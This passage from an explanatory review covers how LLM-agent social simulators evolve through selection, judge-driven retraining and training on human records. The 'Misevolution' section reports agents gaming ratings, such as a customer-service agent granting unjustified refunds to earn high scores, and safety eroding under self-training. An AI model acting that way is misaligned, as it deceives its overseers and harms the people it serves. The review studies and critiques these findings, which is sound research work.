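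Without new variation, one strategy eventually takes over completely. When no strategy has an advantage, each one's probability of taking over equals its initial share. If seven of twelve agents start out generous, generosity becomes universal in 58% of runs. A researcher who ran the simulation only once might see generosity rise smoothly and then stay universal, and could mistake this for selection. LLM agents can also settle on shared conventions without any selection, so agreement alone is weak evidence of selection.

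Researchers need a neutral control to separate the effects of selection from those of luck and the model's writing habits. This is a run with the same turnover and rewriting, but with random choices of which agents to remove and which to use as parents for new ones. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts (instructions given before each task). In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and in another they paid for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, and the model wrote the new agent's prompt by revising that of one of the five most profitable agents. In the neutral control, two random agents left each round, and the model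 revised the prompts of random parents instead. The agents never learned the payment rules or received feedback, so they could not plan around the rules. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
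| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

In the neutral control, which had no selection, two thirds of the founding lineages died out through sampling drift. Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points, half as much as in the market that fined mistakes. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.12), and Pilgrim and colleagues say only that they can't exclude some bias in the rewriting. If the bias is real, the model tends to make prompts more elaborate, and elaborate prompts lead to longer and more accurate working. Subtracting the 29 points from the rise in the market with fines would be wrong, though, because the neutral control replaced about 48 agents per run and the market with fines only about 19, so the neutral prompts were rewritten far more. Final accuracy was still significantly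 higher with fines than without selection, so selection contributed.

### Selection with newer models

The three models in the donor game are several generations old, so their ranking is out of date. Two studies from 2026 apply selection to newer models, but neither repeats the donor game.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Four models wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes, then turned them into computer code. Populations of 12 agents evolved by a Moran process: at each step, a copy of one agent replaces a randomly chosen agent, and agents that earn more are more likely to be copied. This continues until all agents have the same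 attitude. The code doesn't change during a run, so the models' rewriting habits cannot influence the outcome after the start.

When the population began with four agents of each attitude, cooperation was the most frequent winner in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggression won in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, aggression won in 65% of runs on average, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Selection therefore had almost no overall effect in this second condition, even though aggression won most of the runs.

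OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that cooperativeness depends on the model's generation as well as its maker, but the choice of game seems a better explanation. In the earlier study that supplied the method, which used the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation won about as often with GPT-4o (46% of runs, averaged over three prompts) as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (47%), although the same two models had differed widely in the donor game.

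Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reached a bleaker result with larger groups. They simulated 512 users who each choose an AI assistant from one of three models and instruct it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants play games about shared resources in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with a random peer and copies the peer's choice with probability

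*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*peer's payoff* − *own payoff*))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This is the Fermi rule. A user with a payoff of 0.4 who meets a peer with 0.6 switches with a probability of 55%, and a user whose peer did equally well switches with 50%. Each comparison thus favours the better choice only slightly, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

In groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users chose public-spirited assistants at the end, and the groups achieved 4% to 23% of the possible welfare. In groups of 4, 18% to 56% of users chose public-spirited assistants, and welfare was 57% to 91% of what was possible. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than members of other groups and attract imitators. This rarely happens in large anonymous groups, where players also can't single out a defector for retaliation. Group size and game structure therefore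 affect whether cooperation evolves at least as much as the model does.

### Reproduction without inheritance

According to Vallinder and Hughes, copying leads to selection only when agents vary, they pass on their differences, and some of these differences spread better than others. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) places agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic 1996 simulation. Agents find energy on the grid and use it to move and stay alive. They die when they run out, and they can use 150 units of energy to create offspring.

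To study reproduction, the researchers switched off attacks and sharing and used only GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population was expensive to run. Over 200 steps the population grew exponentially, with few deaths. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, but some built up larger reserves first. In a later experiment with other models, the program stopped reproduction at 60 agents.

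The system prompt lists reproduction among the available actions and states how much energy it uses, and each agent's status report names its parent and descendants. Masumori and Ikegami call the reproduction spontaneous because no instruction told the agents to do it. All agents share the same system prompt, and the study describes no strategy or memory that passes from parent to offspring, so an agent that saves energy before reproducing has no evident way to pass on that habit. The experiment shows how a model responds to an option to reproduce and how the population's size changes as a result, but it is not evidence that a population of LLM agents adapts over generations.

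### What the fitness score stands for

Selection in a social simulation has to represent some real process, usually turnover or imitation, because people do not vanish when they earn less than their neighbours and are not duplicated when they succeed.

Turnover is a reasonable interpretation for organisations, because firms that lose money close and new firms copy established ones. It suits the employers in the simulated job market much better than the job seekers. If the simulator deletes bookkeepers who find no work and replaces them with copies of employed ones, unemployment falls because the unemployed have disappeared from the data. Vallinder and Hughes have a different kind of turnover in mind, in which users or companies replace AI agents that perform badly. They say explicitly that they are not modelling human society, so their results shouldn't be cited as evidence of how human norms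 evolve.

Using selection to represent imitation requires evidence that people copy those who earn more. Experiments with human players give limited support for this. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a small grid. Some saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the others saw only the choices. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both groups, and overall levels did not differ significantly. But players who could see earnings were more likely to switch to a neighbour's choice the more that neighbour had out-earned them. A second analysis found slightly less cooperation among these players, but it treated each person's 50 decisions as if they were independent data points.

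Other experiments show that imitation is easy to misread. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, about 75% of players' moves matched the last move of their most successful neighbour. But defection was nearly always the most profitable move, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* compared human play with a simulation in which everyone copies the best neighbour. Depending on its starting conditions, the simulation ended with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, and never at the level people showed, so a rule that resembles human behaviour move by move can still produce the wrong level of cooperation.

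Payoff also leaves out much of what influences people's choices. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users have no brand loyalty, switching costs or preferences beyond payoff, and they present their results as indications of risk, not forecasts. Job seekers also often don't know what others earn. A simulation of imitation should therefore specify who can observe whose success, how often people reconsider and how strongly they respond to a difference in success. Willis and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the strength of this response, although larger groups did worse in every variant.

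Finally, a fitness score can change traits that it does not measure. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the fitness score neither penalised wrong answers nor rewarded right ones. Agents that wrote less also calculated worse, so selection for brevity reduced accuracy too. If a simulator selected job seekers by income, it might make them less honest or less patient only because the backbone model tends to combine those traits with the ones that raise income. Before attributing such a change to the labour market, a researcher would have to check whether the same traits go together in real job seekers.

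## Retraining the model on judged simulation output

Retraining, which YuLan-OneSim calls "evolvable simulation", changes the backbone model itself, whereas selection changes which agents are in the population. After a run, a language model acting as a judge (an "LLM judge") scores or corrects the simulated agents' output, and the simulator trains its backbone model on the corrections. Developers usually measure success by an LLM judge's scores too, so it is hard to tell whether the agents have become more like people or only better at producing output that an LLM judge scores highly.

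### From a low score to new weights

Wang and colleagues divide the work in YuLan-OneSim among four components. Suppose an employer offers the bookkeeper agent a job at well below the usual pay, and the agent refuses. The scores and reasons below are invented.

1. The verifier reads the prompt and the response and scores the response against predefined metrics. The refusal gets 2 points out of 5.
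2. The reasoner writes an explanation of the score, for example that a bookkeeper with several rejections and no income should not turn down work.
3. If the score is below a set threshold, the refiner writes a new response on the basis of the prompt, the old response, the score and the explanation. In the new version, the bookkeeper accepts.
4. The tuner collects all such cases and retrains the backbone model on them.

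An LLM or a person can fill each of the first three roles. Responses that score above the threshold never reach the tuner, so the model trains only on cases the verifier rejected.

The tuner can use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the prompt and the rewritten response, and adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely when the model receives that prompt. Reinforcement learning treats the score as a reward, making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In YuLan-OneSim, it uses the prompt, the original response, the score and the rewritten response. Basic reinforcement learning would work without the rewritten response, but a score of 2 gives little information about what the agent should have done instead.

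Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the developers used in a follow-up study, learns from pairs of responses. It makes the rewritten response more likely relative to the original one, and it uses a saved copy of the model from before the training as its reference. Let *a* be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the rewritten response, and *b* the same factor for the original response. For each pair, DPO tries to minimise

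*loss* = −ln( *a*^β / (*a*^β + *b*^β) )

where β controls how closely the model stays to the saved copy. Before training, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the acceptance and halves that of the refusal, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β set to 1). The score matters only for deciding which pairs enter the training set. Supervised fine-tuning thus trains the bookkeeper to accept, while DPO also trains the bookkeeper not to refuse.

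### What the developers measured

Tang and colleagues tested retraining in GenSim's job market. GPT-4o, a larger model, either scored or rewrote the actions of the LLaMA3-8B agents. The researchers used the scores for PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can move the model, and the rewritten actions for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o then rated how reasonable the retrained agents' behaviour was, from 1 to 5. Both methods raised the ratings, but supervised fine-tuning raised them more, which Tang and colleagues attribute to rewritten actions containing richer information than scores.

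The experiment with several rounds included a frozen control, a run of the same simulation with the mechanism of change, here retraining, switched off. The retrained agents' advantage over this control grew from round to round, so the ratings rose because of the retraining itself and not just the passage of time in the simulation. But GPT-4o provided both the feedback for retraining and the ratings used to measure success.

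In a follow-up, *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, over four rounds of simulation, with an LLM judge rating the output after each round. Supervised fine-tuning improved the models by 3.0% to 3.7%. DPO improved Qwen by 27.4% and Llama by 19.8%. Most of this gain came in the first two or three rounds, after which the scores levelled off.

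The method ranking looks different from GenSim's, where supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning. The results are compatible because PPO in GenSim used only scores, whereas DPO used both the rewritten and the rejected responses. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters probably make many obvious mistakes, so the gains could be smaller with a stronger model.

The original 2025 paper on YuLan-OneSim adds no evidence on this point, although its abstract says that retraining significantly enhances simulation quality. Its experiments measure the quality of automatically written simulation code, the fit to Axelrod's theory and to Brazilian housing prices, the speed with 100,000 agents, and the quality of reports by an automated researcher. None of them compares the simulator before and after retraining. In the follow-up, 120 people played a public goods game, and their average contributions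 across six conditions correlated strongly with the agents' (0.915). This is good evidence about the agents in that game, but the study does not report whether retraining improved or worsened the match.

### Agreement with the judge is not agreement with people

Training simulated agents to score higher with a judge can succeed and still make them less realistic. Suppose 40% of real applicants refuse a poor offer, but only 30% of simulated applicants do. The judge gives 2 points to a refusal and 5 to an acceptance, and in each round the refiner changes half of the refusals to acceptances. If the retrained model exactly reproduces the refiner's mix of refusals and acceptances, the simulation changes as follows.

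| | Agents who refuse | Gap to real applicants | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 30% | 10 points | 4.10 |
| After round 1 | 15% | 25 points | 4.55 |
| After round 2 | 7.5% | 32.5 points | 4.78 |
| After round 3 | 3.75% | 36.25 points | 4.89 |

The score rises in every round while the gap more than triples. The gains also shrink from round to round, much as they did in the follow-up study. The follow-up's scores would therefore look similar if its agents had become less realistic, though this doesn't show that they did. The example is also rather mild, because it assumes that the model learns from the whole corrected mix. YuLan-OneSim's tuner trains only on the rewritten responses, which in this case are all acceptances.

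Each of these corrections could be sensible on its own. A bookkeeper with no income might well accept a poor offer, and a judge can't tell from a single prompt that the population contains too few people who refuse. A judge that reads one response at a time can assess whether the response is plausible, but not whether the right share of agents gives it. GenSim's criterion, reasonableness, makes this worse because real people often act unreasonably. A more capable judge would not necessarily help, since it might just remove unreasonable behaviour more consistently.

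Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. *DoppelVet* (2026), which studies agents that modify themselves, describes pairs of updates that differ in safety but get identical readings from a verifier, so no threshold can separate them. The same would be true of a realistic and an unrealistic update that got identical scores from a realism judge.

There is evidence that judges overrate agents trained on their verdicts. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B to pursue social goals in conversation, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. The model learned first from GPT-4's conversations and then from its own, using only those that GPT-4 rated highly for achieving the goal. On 14 hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 out of 10 and a GPT-4 agent 5.89, while human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the human scores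 widened during training.

However, human raters also found that the training made the model better at achieving its goals, and they scored its believability 2.05 points higher than the untrained model's. A rising score from a judge can therefore reflect a real improvement but exaggerate its size. The models in this experiment are old, and newer judges may agree with people more closely. Researchers still have to check this on the retrained agents, because a judge that rated the original agents accurately may misjudge agents that have learned from its ratings.

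A mathematical result helps explain both the early gains and the later trouble. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on what is left. They prove for linear regression that the model moves towards the verifier's own view of the truth, which they call its knowledge center. Roughly,

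*squared distance after k rounds* ≤ ρ^(2*k*) × *initial squared distance* + *sampling noise*

where the distance is the expected distance from the verifier's view, and ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.7, only about 12% of the initial squared distance remains after three rounds, apart from the noise, which disappears if the number of accepted items keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up the process but doesn't change where it ends.

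Suppose the judge gives its highest scores to output in which 30% of applicants refuse a poor offer, while 40% of real applicants refuse one. If 10% of the agents refuse at first, retraining moves them towards 30%, which is closer to real people but still ten points short. If 38% refuse at first, retraining with the same judge moves them down towards 30%, further from real people. Agents that had come to match what their judge scores highest would level off as they did in the follow-up study, but so would small models that had reached the limit of their abilities.

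Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits that had started from only 500 real images. Over 40 rounds, the generator improved considerably with a verifier trained on 60,000 images, but with weaker verifiers it plateaued early or even got worse. The proof doesn't cover language models, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that these may have no single true model to converge to. It also assumes a verifier that only accepts or rejects. A refiner that writes the replacement probably influences the agents more, because its text carries more of its biases than a yes or no would.

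### Why developers correct their simulators anyway

The developers' main argument is that uncorrected errors accumulate. If an agent accepts two full-time jobs at once, or an employer hires someone who never applied, the mistake enters other agents' memories and affects later rounds. This is a good reason to correct such mistakes. A judge can recognise them from the prompt and the rules of the simulation, without knowing how often real people behave in a certain way, so the objection about circular scores is weak here. Whether to refuse a poor offer is a different kind of question, and a simulator could reasonably let the judge correct errors like these while leaving decisions about poor offers alone.

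Wang and colleagues also argue that records of real social behaviour are often hard to obtain because of privacy, ethics and limited access. That is true, but testing a simulator takes far fewer records than training it. A random sample of 100 real applicants would put the share who refuse at 40%, give or take about ten points, which is more than enough to show that agents who refuse less than 4% of the time are wrong. (Training directly on human records is a separate method, with problems of its own.)

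Human raters can also replace the LLM judge. Wang and colleagues call their simulator a "social science gym" in which users pass on their social knowledge to the model. Experts may know how often applicants refuse, which would bring new information into the retraining loop. However, a person who rates one response at a time, like the LLM, cannot see what share of agents refuse. Asking people what they did in such a situation would be more informative.

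Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges may be biased, that human ratings were too expensive for a systematic comparison, and that nobody has examined how reliably LLMs find and correct errors across different social scenarios. Developers and critics therefore agree that the judge may be wrong, but they disagree about how much evidence a higher score provides. Without a human comparison, it supports only the claim that the agents now behave more as the judge prefers.

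### Model collapse

Judged retraining is one kind of closed training loop, in which models learn from text that they or their predecessors generated. The best-known warning about such loops is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), which defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose rare cases and later converge on a narrow range of outputs that barely resembles the original data.

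Rare behaviours disappear mainly because every training set is finite. If 1% of agents in a job market turn down every offer, a random sample of 100 agents has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of them. A model trained only on such a sample would have no record of these agents, and neither would its successors. This is the same sampling drift that occurs among agents, but it acts on training examples. In the simplest case, one behaviour eventually replaces all the others. Errors in the training procedure and models too simple to represent the data can make more behaviours disappear.

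The proofs assume that each generation learns only from the output of the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues also repeatedly retrained a small language model, OPT-125m, on generated versions of Wikipedia articles, and it became clearly worse at predicting the real articles. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

Later papers disagree about how general the problem is. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that developers can prevent collapse, not just delay it, by keeping the real data and adding each new batch of generated data to it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero.

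Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that a model trained on a mix of real and synthetic data does worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) considers whether errors grow without limit over successive generations. They do when new data replace the old, but not when the data accumulate. Both papers can be right, since a model can be worse than one trained on real data without getting worse each generation. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) takes the middle position that accumulation prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely.

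A simulator that retrains for four rounds is far from the endless loop in the proofs, and its judge makes the training data more selective, but it can still lose rare behaviour. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that the same loop arises when developers take a model trained on real data and repeatedly fine-tune it on generated data, as happens in both simulators. Keeping the original human data, the proposed remedy, cannot help a simulator that has none. If LLMs fill all the roles in YuLan-OneSim, every training example is generated text, and saving examples from earlier rounds only preserves more of it.

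The judge can also remove rare behaviour systematically, even from a large population. Among 10,000 agents, about 100 would turn down every offer. That is too many to disappear by chance, but if the judge rates them as unreasonable, it could have the refiner rewrite them all. Yi and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated selection by a reward raised the average reward and destroyed diversity. Such a loss would be a serious problem for simulations, because LLM agents already vary too little. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than those of humans.

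### Misevolution

Retraining can also change traits that the judge never scores. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls it "misevolution" when an agent's attempts to improve itself have unintended, sometimes harmful results. The paper examines four things that such an agent can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to solve a task).

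To test changes in the model itself, one study compared several models before and after training on tasks they had generated themselves, such as coding problems. Every model became less safe on measures such as how often it avoided harmful responses. In two models followed through 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. After one agent learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks chosen to address its recent failures, the share of risky test tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) includes this result in its review of such safety failures.

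Safety declined even when the training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, so checking the data for harmful content would not have prevented the decline. The decline was also hard to reverse, as additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Memory could have similar effects without any retraining. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had collected advice from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. When the prompt described the memories as references and not rules, refusals rose to 66.9%. In a customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, then changed suddenly after it granted an unjustified refund and received a high rating. It began to offer refunds to get good ratings. Researchers who test a simulator only at the beginning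 and the end could not tell whether it changed suddenly, like this agent, or gradually, as with the change in the weights.

These experiments measured safety, and most of the agents were built to complete tasks, not to represent people. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests is not necessarily a less realistic simulation of a person. The direction of the change also depends on the training. The social training in *SOTOPIA-π* made its model safer and less toxic, which is good for an assistant but could make a simulated online forum less realistic, because some people in real forums are rude. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes selection that ignores relevant constraints as a possible cause of harmful change, but explicitly does not treat this as proof that usefulness and safety must conflict.

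The risk of side effects does carry over to simulators, and selection by income has the same risk. Retraining on a judge's scores for how reasonable job seekers are might also make their politics more alike, and the scores would not show this. A developer would have to measure such traits separately before and after each retraining.

### Isolated agent societies

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the YuLan-OneSim team, make the broadest claim about closed loops. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, they argue in four steps that a society of agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once.

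1. There is an ideal distribution of outputs, π\*, which gives nearly all its probability to safe ones. The distance between π\* and the society's actual outputs in round *t*, *P*ₜ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π\*(*z*) · ln(π\*(*z*) / *P*ₜ(*z*)) over all possible outputs *z*. It is large when the society hardly ever produces outputs that are common in the ideal.
2. In every round, the agents together generate a sample of *N* outputs, which they may filter by their own criteria. Each agent then retrains to make this sample as probable as possible, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning.
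3. Isolation means that the next state of the society depends only on its current state, and no new information about π\* comes in. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, the agents' weights then cannot contain more information about π\* after a round than before it.
4. A kind of safe output with a probability of 1/*N* is missing from the sample about 37% of the time. The argument assumes that outputs lose probability, on average, when the sample contains nothing similar to them. Rare safe behaviour therefore tends to fade, and the divergence grows.

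The third step is sound, but it shows only that information about π\* cannot increase, and the information could stay the same forever. The argument that it declines depends on the assumption in the fourth step, and applies only once some safe behaviour has become rare. The formal conclusion is therefore that isolated evolution "typically" makes safety worse, which is weaker than the impossibility claimed in the abstract.

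The assumption is also doubtful for neural networks, because training often affects behaviour that has little to do with the training examples. Shao and colleagues' models trained themselves on coding and became worse at handling harmful requests. Unrelated training might also preserve a safe behaviour. As of November 2026, *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* still treats it as an open question whether a loop without human input can stay safe. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that when a system generates both its training data and its evaluator, earlier guarantees are no longer certified and may hold, weaken gradually or fail.

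*The Devil Behind Moltbook* also reports experiments with two systems of agents that ran on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the system that changed by reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. In the system that accumulated memories, resistance to adversarial prompts declined more slowly, but accuracy on the truthfulness test fell faster. These results agree with the prediction, but neither system used the kind of retraining described in the second step. The results therefore don't show that rare safe behaviour faded for the reason given in the argument.

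The remaining evidence comes from conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents founded a mock religion and discussed the destruction of humanity. Moltbook is a poor example of an isolated society. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that determine the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules, and some people used the platform for spam campaigns. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour using the timing of posts, since agents left alone post at regular intervals. Without such a separation, a strange conversation may be something a person staged as a joke.

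For a social simulator, the relevant ideal is the distribution of real human behaviour. The argument also has to account for the judge, because an agent population judged by GPT-4o is not isolated. GPT-4o may know things about people that the backbone model doesn't. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* proposes an outside verifier as its first remedy. It also proposes making the models' outputs more random, which would add variety to a simulation but not necessarily the variety found among real people.

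If nobody adds data about people, however, the agents and the judge together form a closed system, and the data processing inequality applies to it without the doubtful assumption about rare outputs. Retraining can transfer information from the judge to the backbone model, and it can help the backbone model make better use of the information it already has. But if neither model started with the information that 40% of real applicants refuse a poor offer, no number of rounds will supply it, and someone will have to collect it from applicants.

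## Training simulated change on records of human behaviour

Developers can train agents on records of how people reacted, instead of having a judge rate whether a simulated reaction is reasonable. These records add information about people, which is missing from retraining when only LLMs act as judges. For the simulated job market, a developer could collect the salaries that real applicants asked for after each rejection and train the bookkeeper on them. The closest systems use online discussions, because records of those are plentiful. They reproduce shifts in a crowd's mix of opinions, but they don't follow how any one person's opinion changes.

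### MF-LLM

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates how users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, respond to a news story or rumour. "MF" stands for mean field, an idea from physics in which each individual interacts with an average of all individuals instead of with each of the others separately. For 300 users, this replaces 44,850 pairs with 300 links between a user and the average. In MF-LLM, the average is a written summary of the discussion, about 200 words long.

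1. The summary starts empty. During a warm-up phase, a language model (the summary model) updates it from real responses. In one evaluation, the simulation took over after the first 50 users.
2. A new group of users joins the discussion. A second language model (the response model) receives each user's profile, the topic and the current summary, and writes a comment or repost.
3. The summary model reads the old summary and the new responses, and writes a new summary. It covers the balance of support and opposition, the main opinions and emotions, and whether people believe the story.
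4. The next group responds to the new summary, and so on.

Each simulated user responds only once. If anger rises during a run, later users are angrier than earlier ones, but nobody has become angrier.

Mi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on real discussions. For the response model, the loss is the usual one in supervised fine-tuning:

*response loss* = −Σ ln *P*(*real response* | *profile, topic, summary*)

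It is low if the model gives a high probability to what each user really wrote. The summary model has a loss with two parts:

*summary loss* = *divergence from the original model* − β · Σ ln *P*(*real next responses* | *summary*)

The first part penalises text that the original language model would have been unlikely to write, which trains the summary model to include less detail about the past. The second part rewards summaries that help to predict the next responses. With β set to 2, a detail is worth including only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This trade-off is known as an information bottleneck.

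### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The divergence in the summary loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *The Devil Behind Moltbook* uses to measure how far a society of agents is from the ideal. Here it is also the main measure of how well the simulated crowd matches the real one. If *p* is the real share of each kind of response and *q* the simulated share, then

*KL*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* · ln(*p* / *q*)

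The divergence is zero if the shares are identical, and it has no upper limit. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | KL divergence from real responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real responses | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Simulation A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.025 |
| Simulation B | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0.45 |

For simulation A, the calculation is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) = 0 − 0.086 + 0.112, or about 0.025. Simulation B puts about twice as many responses in the wrong category as simulation A, but its divergence is 18 times as large because simulation B has almost no supporters. This makes KL divergence useful for detecting when a simulation has lost a minority group.

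It also makes the measure unstable in small samples. If a simulation produces no supporters, the divergence is infinite unless the program replaces the zero with a small number. Mi and colleagues estimated the mix of responses at each step from the 16 nearest users. A view that 10% of the crowd holds is missing from a random sample of 16 about 19% of the time (0.9^16). A few such steps can dominate an average, so small differences in average divergence between two simulators mean little.

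### Results on Weibo discussions

The data come from a public collection of about 5,000 discussions with 100 to 1,000 users each, on topics from crime to sport. Mi and colleagues set aside 4,000 discussions for training and 1,000 for testing, though training converged after 400. GPT-4o-mini classified real and simulated responses by stance, sentiment and six other features. The evaluation therefore still uses an LLM, but only to label text, not to determine what a realistic person would do.

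The simplest baseline gave the response model a profile and a topic but no information about other users. With the small model Qwen2-1.5B, this baseline had an average KL divergence of 0.97. The fully trained MF-LLM had 0.51, which is 47% lower. Two other baselines added either the most recent or the most popular responses to the prompt, and both did worse than the simplest one, at about 1.28. A separate comparison measured the contributions of the summary and the training.

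| Version | KL divergence | Average loss on real responses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither summary nor training | 1.05 | 4.21 |
| Training only | 0.75 | 2.42 |
| Summary only | 0.62 | 4.09 |
| Summary and training | 0.48 | 2.90 |

Adding the summary, with or without training, improved the match with the crowd more than training alone did, although the version with only training was the best at predicting what individual users wrote. Mi and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning treats each response as independent. In a simulation, each response affects later ones, so a model can predict single responses well and still produce the wrong sequence. A developer who trained the bookkeeper only to predict the next salary demand could have the same problem.

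Larger models did worse in this test. GPT-4o-mini with the summary had a divergence of 1.65, and many of its simulated users wrote nearly the same sentence about how heartbreaking the news was. That model is old, but the result shows that a more capable model does not necessarily simulate more varied users.

### M²Sim

Errors in MF-LLM build up over long discussions. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the written summary. A phrase like "the crowd is cooling down" does not specify how many people are still angry, so each agent can interpret it differently. Their system, M²Sim, adds explicit numbers.

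The macro part is a small neural network that predicts what share of the crowd is positive, neutral or negative, and assigns each active user an opinion state. Its inputs are the previous shares, the written summary, the profiles of active users, and outside messages such as official statements. The micro part, a fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, generates each user's response from their opinion state and profile, the shares, the summary and the outside messages. The responses go into the next summary, which the macro part uses as input in the following step.

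Zhang and colleagues trained both parts to look ahead. The macro part starts from the real shares at some point in a discussion and predicts several steps, using its own earlier predictions as input. It is penalised when its predictions differ from what happened, which teaches it to cope with its own errors. For the micro part, the program generates four candidate responses, estimates how the crowd would develop over the next 30 steps after each, and weights the training by these estimates.

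They also give a short proof of why simulations without opinion states get stuck. Suppose 60% of responses are negative, new responses are on average at least 2 percentage points more negative than that, and the summary understates the negative share by at most 1 point. The negative majority then grows by at least 1 point per step on average. But the proof assumes that agents lean towards the majority, which is already most of the conclusion.

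The tests used Weibo discussions with more than 1,000 steps, and a new collection of discussions from Weibo and the video platform Douyin in which public opinion reversed. In one, an unlikely finalist in a mathematics competition drew widespread admiration until officials found that the rules had been broken. The longest discussion had about 40,000 interactions. The table gives average KL divergences.

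| Test | Profile and topic only | MF-LLM | M²Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo discussions, 300 steps | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Weibo discussions, full length | 1.830 | 1.249 | 0.309 |
| Discussions with a reversal, full length | 5.488 | 1.643 | 0.543 |

Over 300 steps, M²Sim is hardly better than MF-LLM, but over full discussions its divergence is 75% lower. Removing the look-ahead training of the macro part raises the divergence over full discussions from 0.309 to 0.877 but doesn't change it over 300 steps. A short test therefore can't show whether a simulator will stay accurate in a long run.

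Zhang and colleagues also compared the GPT-4o-mini labels with human labels for 500 responses. The two agreed 89% of the time overall but less reliably on sentiment, so the results for emotions deserve less trust than 89% agreement would justify.

M²Sim gives users opinion states but doesn't model how one person changes. In each step, the macro part generates new states for the active users without carrying forward their states from earlier appearances. The paper describes this as capturing "gradual individual shifts", but only the crowd as a whole develops continuously.

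### What the tests held out

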